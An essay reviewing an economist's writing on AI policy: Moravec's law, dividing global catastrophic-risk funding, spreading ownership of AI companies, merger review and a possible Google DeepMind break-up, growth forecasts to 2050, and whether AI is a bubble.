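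These results support the prediction more than the reasons behind it. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took some 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. So much computation is hard to reconcile with the idea that high-level reasoning needs little computing power, at least as machines do it today. AI may also have progressed quickly in mathematics because computers can check proofs, which gives a model a clear signal of when it is right. Moravec thought sight and movement were harder to copy because evolution had spent longer perfecting them. Epoch AI considers this explanation important but inadequate.

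Some evidence also supports the other half of the law. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. But the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates models' weaknesses. The five best models still answered at least 96% correctly on a single try. Machines now see quite well, but an exam can't show whether they can do physical tasks such as cleaning a kitchen.

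The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to Moravec's paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that many tasks are easy for both people and computers, and that programmers automate thousands of them every day without anyone remarking on it. Others, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both. People talk about the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other because they are surprising, and then mistake them for a rule.

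Hillebrandt's draft is open to this objection because his main examples, driverless cars and GPT-3, are famous surprises. But his law can still hold without the general rule, since it only requires people's forecasts to be wrong in a consistent direction. Several famous open problems in mathematics were hard for both humans and AI until AI solved them this year, and most forecasters had expected slower progress.

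Fast progress in AI doesn't by itself show that too little is spent on safety. If AI arrives sooner than people think, there is less time to prepare, which makes early work more urgent but may also make the problem harder to solve. Fast progress also doesn't show how dangerous the technology is. Someone who accepted Moravec's law but thought advanced AI would be easy to control could consistently decline to spend more on safety.

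### A portfolio or AI first

Many longtermists think AI risk should be the top priority. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* calls the challenges of advanced AI the most pressing that humanity faces, citing their scale, urgency and the neglect of promising work on them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. On these estimates, if other things were equal, a dollar spent on reducing AI risk would do 100 times as much good as one spent on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

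Other things don't stay equal as the money grows. Suppose that each 1% increase in funding solves the same percentage of any of these problems. The best way to divide a fund is then in proportion to the size of the risks. With Ord's odds, and ignoring what others already spend, a fund of $1.15 trillion would go as follows:

| | Ord's odds | Share of the fund | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 74% | $850 billion |
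| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 25% | $283 billion |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | $8.5 billion |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | $8.5 billion |

Even a government that fully accepted Ord's odds would divide its spending among several risks, though unevenly. But if the world currently spends much less than three times as much on AI risk as on engineered pandemics, a private donor with $10,000 should give it all to AI, because that sum is too small to close the gap. Hillebrandt's target for governments is therefore compatible with telling donors to put AI first.

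The main disagreement is over the odds and whether to count only existential risks. A finance minister who cares about floods and failed harvests would give climate change far more than 0.7%. IDOS (2026), a German development research institute, cites an estimate that limiting climate change would cost 5% of world GDP until 2050, which is five times Hillebrandt's fund. His summary includes no rule for how countries should divide the money. Without one, each would probably spend its share on the risks its voters already recognise, and in 2020 few voters were thinking about AI.

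On the other hand, a fund for AI alone might never have existed. Low-lying countries have good reason to sign an agreement that covers climate change, and poor countries have good reason to sign one that covers pandemics. A quarter of a large fund could do more for AI safety than all of a small one. Someone worried about AI could sensibly propose a broad target for this reason, but Hillebrandt doesn't give it in the summary, and someone who thought the risks were about equal could make the same proposal.

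The categories also overlap. In August 2023 Hillebrandt shared BlueDot Impact's *Overview of AI risk exacerbation*, which covers how AI might worsen older dangers, on the online forum LessWrong. The overview describes researchers who changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. AI might also help a country find its rival's nuclear submarines, which would weaken deterrence, though experts dispute whether this is feasible. Sharing the overview doesn't mean Hillebrandt endorses its claims. But if those claims are right, some spending reduces both AI risk and another global risk. For example, checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences protects people from pandemics and from one of the worst misuses of AI.

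## His turn to AI governance and the proposals it produced

Hillebrandt began posting regularly about AI in the autumn of 2023. In May 2026, his Forum page showed his 20 latest entries. Judging by their titles, five of the eight from October 2023 to June 2025 are mainly about AI, compared with none of the 12 from October 2019 to February 2023.

Those numbers are small, and three of the five AI posts appeared between 29 October and 1 November 2023, just as the British government was hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Hillebrandt also kept writing about his older subjects, with posts in 2024 on growth, clean energy and donations to American Democrats. The AI posts didn't bring him more readers, since all five drew 144 points in total and a single essay on growth from the same period drew 130.

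Hillebrandt also rewrote his profile. The older version lists global priorities research, longtermism, global catastrophic risks and economics. The newer one puts AI first and leaves out longtermism and catastrophic risks. He probably made the change after May 2023, because the comments displayed with the older version mention a Google memo that leaked that month. Several of those comments are about AI, so he was already discussing the subject before he added it to his profile.

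His interest in AI goes back further. His 2018 essay on mission hedging singled out AI safety as a promising use of the strategy. In *Corporate Global Catastrophic Risks (C-GCRs)*, published the following June, Hillebrandt (2019) wrote that AI is dangerous only because competition keeps developers from slowing down until they know how to make it safe. That post is a few months too old for the list of 20. Two of his undated drafts are also about AI. His output therefore changed more clearly than his level of concern. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and almost everyone wrote more about AI afterwards, which may be enough to explain the timing. Forum titles are also an incomplete record of his writing, because he publishes a Substack newsletter too.

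### Spreading the ownership of AI companies

Most of Hillebrandt's proposals for AI concern who owns the companies that build it. In 2019 he suggested more widely spreading shares in all large companies. A later draft, which he summarises in *List of current research projects*, applies the idea to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

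He expects wider ownership to make companies less willing to harm outsiders. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company $10 billion but do $50 billion of damage around the world. A founder with 20% of the shares gains $2 billion and suffers almost none of the damage. A country that owns 5% of the company and suffers 5% of the damage gains $500 million and loses $2.5 billion, so it wants the company to wait.

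He also expects less racing between companies. Suppose two companies are competing for a $100 billion market, and either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by skipping safety tests. Someone who owns only one of them gains $20 billion in expectation if it skips the tests. Someone with equal stakes in both gains nothing, because one company's gain is the other's loss, but would still be affected by any accident.

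The other benefit described in the draft is that power becomes less concentrated, so a single malevolent owner can do less harm. Hillebrandt thinks the idea is politically realistic because investors who diversify also get better returns for their risk, and countries that diversify are less exposed to a slump at home.

The argument about harm is weakest for existential risk. A founder would die in the catastrophe too, so one who takes the risk presumably thinks it is small. Spreading the shares doesn't correct that belief, though it may give more cautious people a vote.

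Hillebrandt proposes that governments set up sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), have them hold a stake in every company in the world, and give citizens tax breaks for investing globally. By his 2019 figures, Americans kept 78% of their share portfolios in American companies, which made up only a third of the world market.

The remaining policy is a self-assessed tax. A company declares what its local business is worth, pays a percentage of that value each year, and must sell the business to anyone who offers the declared price. If Apple's British arm were worth £20 billion and the rate were 5%, an honest declaration would cost Apple £1 billion a year. Declaring £5 billion would cut the bill to £250 million, but a rival could then buy the business for a quarter of its value. Hillebrandt proposed this in 2019 as a solution to tax avoidance. It spreads ownership only in a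 loose sense, since the public receives part of the profits but no stock in the company.

In 2019 he also suggested that governments use the sovereign wealth funds' dividends to pay regulators, so that the team regulating Apple would grow whenever Apple did. A Forum member, MichaelA, objected that regulators would then have a reason to go easy on the companies that fund them. Hillebrandt accepted this in theory but thought the effect would be weak. One of his reasons was that regulators don't have much influence on a company, which fits poorly with the plan's aim of making regulators more powerful.

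Larks, a Forum member and former equity analyst, had broader objections. Hillebrandt had compared companies with states by their budgets, and Larks pointed out that Australia has submarines, prisons and the power to tax, while Walmart depends on people choosing to buy from it. Larks also argued that taking power from companies mostly hands it to governments, which have repeatedly come close to nuclear war. Hillebrandt called the review excellent and agreed with many of its points. He replied that a sovereign wealth fund needn't interfere much in the market, and that tax breaks for private investors would interfere even less.

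### Bostrom's version, and whether shares give control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since proposed something similar. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), he suggests that one or more companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government regulation, while people and governments worldwide buy their shares. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. He thinks investors would be less inclined to seize a project they partly own, and that rival countries might be a little less willing to race against it.

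Bostrom considers his model fairer than a project run by the American government, which would leave out 96% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. World share ownership has a coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project would have one of 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Both figures are very high, so in practice Bostrom's model would still leave most people with next to nothing unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

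The two proposals differ on competition. In one variant of Bostrom's model, a single company leads and buys up its competitors, and the American government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it. Bostrom doesn't say whether this is better than having several companies, but notes that a company with competitors may achieve little by withholding a harmful product, because another will sell it. Hillebrandt also blames competition for AI risk, yet in his posts on mergers he wants regulators to protect competition.

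One objection to both proposals is that owning shares may not give anyone control. Bostrom's example has classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held just 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Hillebrandt's funds would invest passively, so they might not use even the votes they had. And whoever operates a very powerful AI system might ignore the shareholders.

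Bostrom replies that courts, laws and habits already support property rights, so those rights may be sturdier than a new institution built for AGI. He also leaves the host government free to block products or halt development. This helps while the government is stronger than the company, but less if AI changes that balance, which is when control would matter most.

### Mergers and hiring deals

In the four days around the Bletchley summit, Hillebrandt posted twice about market power and once about the summit's declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. He made no proposal of his own in the post about the declaration. In the earliest post, he argued that the big technology companies had shared the gains from AI so far, but that the market would become more concentrated in the long run.

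The next day, in *M&A in AI*, Hillebrandt (2023) argued that these companies had bought so many AI start-ups that investing in new ones had become unprofitable, which had reduced funding. Venture capitalists backed 500 new AI start-ups worldwide in 2013, 1,200 in 2018 and 746 in 2021. He wanted regulators to look at the long-term effects of each merger and to make the companies prove that it would do no harm.

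These figures end the year before ChatGPT was released, and Hillebrandt's post lists the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised since. But much of that money came from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Hillebrandt thought that in a more competitive market, labs with better AI could have bought the data and computing power they needed and overtaken the big companies. Despite these partnerships, OpenAI and Anthropic have become two of the three leading developers, alongside Google.

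The post also complicates his ownership proposal. Hillebrandt notes that investors who own shares in several competing companies may let them compete less, which can raise prices and slow innovation. But these investors also profit when one company's research helps another, so they may fund more of it. In industries where research spreads easily, he reports, moving from a low to a high level of common ownership is associated with 13% more patents, weighted by how often others cite them. If AI is such an industry, spreading the shares could speed up its development, which would be good for growth but contrary to the aim of the draft on transformative AI.

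Companies have since found ways to get much of what a merger offers without buying a company. In a reverse acquihire, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and best researchers but doesn't buy the start-up. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) includes a looser example from June 2025, when Meta paid $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI. Scale's chief executive and several top researchers left for Meta, and Scale cut 200 jobs the next month. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, has signalled that it will treat hiring deals more like mergers, according to the University of Bern's *Prof. Igor Letina on Acquihires in AI*. Hillebrandt's rule would also need to cover these deals, or companies could avoid it by hiring people instead of buying firms.

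### Should regulators break up Google DeepMind?

In 2019 Hillebrandt thought breaking up large companies was politically hopeless, and told Larks he wasn't proposing it. But by April 2024, in *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, he wanted regulators to consider breaking up one of the world's leading AI labs.

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. Hillebrandt says no regulator examined the deal because the rules were based on a company's revenue, and DeepMind had little. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Colbourn (2023), in *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hillebrandt wanted regulators to review both the purchase and the merger. He thought they could review an internal merger because British regulators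 had already intervened in companies under common ownership.

He gives five reasons. Google publishes more high-quality AI research than any university. It pays little British tax on DeepMind's work, and once waived $1.5 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's AI improves YouTube's recommendations, which he thinks may polarise voters. He accuses DeepMind of breaking an agreement about the health records of 1.6 million British patients. Finally, Google is an American defence contractor, so Britain might have national security reasons to act.

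Only the complaint about dominance is a clear reason to split the company. Governments can deal with tax avoidance by changing tax law, and with misuse of health records by enforcing privacy law. Hillebrandt concedes that Britain's national security law might not apply retroactively to 2014. Britain would also be risking its best lab, which by his figures accounts for 80% of the country's citations in top AI papers.

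He then takes three historical cases from an essay by a writer he calls Smith:

- Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, lived on the profits of America's telephone monopoly. After the government broke up the monopoly, the labs declined and American telecoms fell behind.
- Intel dominated computer chips, grew complacent and missed the market for AI chips. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, could go the same way.
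- The American government threatened to break up Microsoft but settled for limits on how it used its monopoly. Microsoft later recovered and helped to build OpenAI.

The Bell Labs and Microsoft cases count against breaking up Google, and the Intel case counts in favor. But all three are about how to get more innovation. Someone who fears that AI is moving too fast would draw the opposite conclusions. For them, the decline of Bell Labs would be a reason to break up Google, and complacency at Google would be good.

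Forum readers argued about this. One suspected that the real aim was to reduce AI risk by making DeepMind less competitive, and asked Hillebrandt to say so openly. Another thought a break-up would increase the risk, because Google would rebuild its own lab, adding a competitor to the race, and companies that had just lost billions to an antitrust case would be afraid to meet and agree on a slowdown. A third expected an independent DeepMind to race harder because it would need its own revenue, whereas inside Google it could be funded by advertising.

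On the other side, a reader argued that a break-up would make it more expensive for DeepMind to build larger models, and that DeepMind and OpenAI would find it easier to cooperate than Google and Microsoft would. Hillebrandt replied that he had only said the idea deserved more study, and that he wasn't sure whether it would increase or decrease AI risk. He thought a break-up might be a more elegant approach than pausing AI, which would certainly leave consumers somewhat worse off.

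The disagreement depends on what an independent DeepMind would do for money, and nobody in the discussion had much evidence about that. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has since proposed a framework that allows for a coordinated slowdown among the leading labs, as *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* reports. He might find it easier to commit an independent company to a slowdown, but if Google kept a lab of its own, Google would have to agree separately.

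In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd suggests getting around such disputes by preferring measures that look helpful, or at least harmless, from many points of view. A break-up fails that test because it helps under some assumptions about racing and does harm under others. Reviewing the mergers comes closer to passing, and it is the part of the proposal Hillebrandt argues for most firmly.

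### Growth without catastrophe

A few weeks later Hillebrandt returned to economic growth. In *GDP per capita in 2050* (Hillebrandt, 2024), he combines existing forecasts to describe what the world will look like if nothing extraordinary happens. India's income per person rises from $8,000 in 2020 to $26,000 in 2050, and China's from $19,000 to $43,000, after adjusting for local prices. The average Chinese person would then be about as rich as the average Japanese person is today.

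He calls this a "soft lower bound" on how much the world will change. It assumes there is no catastrophe, so it isn't a lower bound on how rich people will be. The assumption excludes war, pandemics and AI disasters, which he worries about elsewhere. One reader complained that the essay ignored pollution, geopolitics and broken supply chains, and would have been surprised if the forecasts proved to be even an upper bound. Hillebrandt answered that he had described an optimistic case without disasters such as a new cold war, which he still thought somewhat likely.

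The forecasts also vary. One of his sources puts India's income in 2050 at $17,000 instead of $26,000. In a wider survey, Liu and McKibbin (2025, *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*) also found that forecasters disagree about developing countries, though they roughly agree about rich ones. Most expect growth per person to keep slowing, as Hillebrandt does when he extends the recent trend.

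The essay's main contribution on AI is to explain how ordinary economic growth could speed up its development. If India and China come to employ as many researchers per person as Russia and Japan do today, the world's research workforce would double from about 10 million. More researchers would develop more efficient algorithms and cheaper chips. Growth would also provide more money for larger models. Hillebrandt cites estimates that the cost of the most expensive training run will eventually reach a ceiling of about 1% of American GDP. In his table, that ceiling rises from about $200 billion in 2020 to $340 billion in 2050.

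This complicates his 2020 call for donors to promote growth in poor countries. He points out here that military and research budgets rise along with GDP, which increases the risks from AI and synthetic biology. An unfinished appendix lists effects in the other direction, such as growth making countries more stable and democracies rarely fighting each other. He doesn't estimate which effects are larger, so the essay leaves open whether faster growth makes the world safer.

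He also cites experts who put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so these odds now look low, and a 2050 without transformative AI looks less like the default.

### Is AI a bubble?

By contrast, Hillebrandt's latest AI post on the list, *Try o3-pro in ChatGPT for $1 (is AI a bubble?)* (June 2025), is partly a tip about a cheap trial of an OpenAI model and partly an argument that investors are paying too much for AI companies.

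He thought training ever larger models was bringing diminishing returns. Companies were instead letting models reason longer before answering, which costs money every time someone asks a question. OpenAI had converted 11.5 million of its first 200 million weekly users into paying customers, but only about 3.5 million of the next 200 million. Users could also switch easily to a rival model. He therefore considered $10 billion a year in revenue unrealistic.

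A commenter replied that OpenAI said it had already reached that rate, and that the share of paying users looked worse because the company had recently made it easier to sign up for free, while revenue had tripled in a year. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts. In March 2026 the analyst Ben Thompson concluded in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* that AI was not in a bubble.

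Revenue alone doesn't show whether investors have overpaid, since a company can grow quickly and still be worth less than its share price implies. The post is also hard to reconcile with Hillebrandt's worries about mergers. If AI models become interchangeable and competition drives profits down, as he argues here, the big companies have less market power to abuse.

But he also used the possible bubble to forecast AI progress, doubting that companies could recover the cost of the models that others expected by 2027, trained with 100 times more computing power. He would have forecast the pace of progress better by trusting his own Moravec's law, under which AI masters cognitive tasks sooner than people expect.
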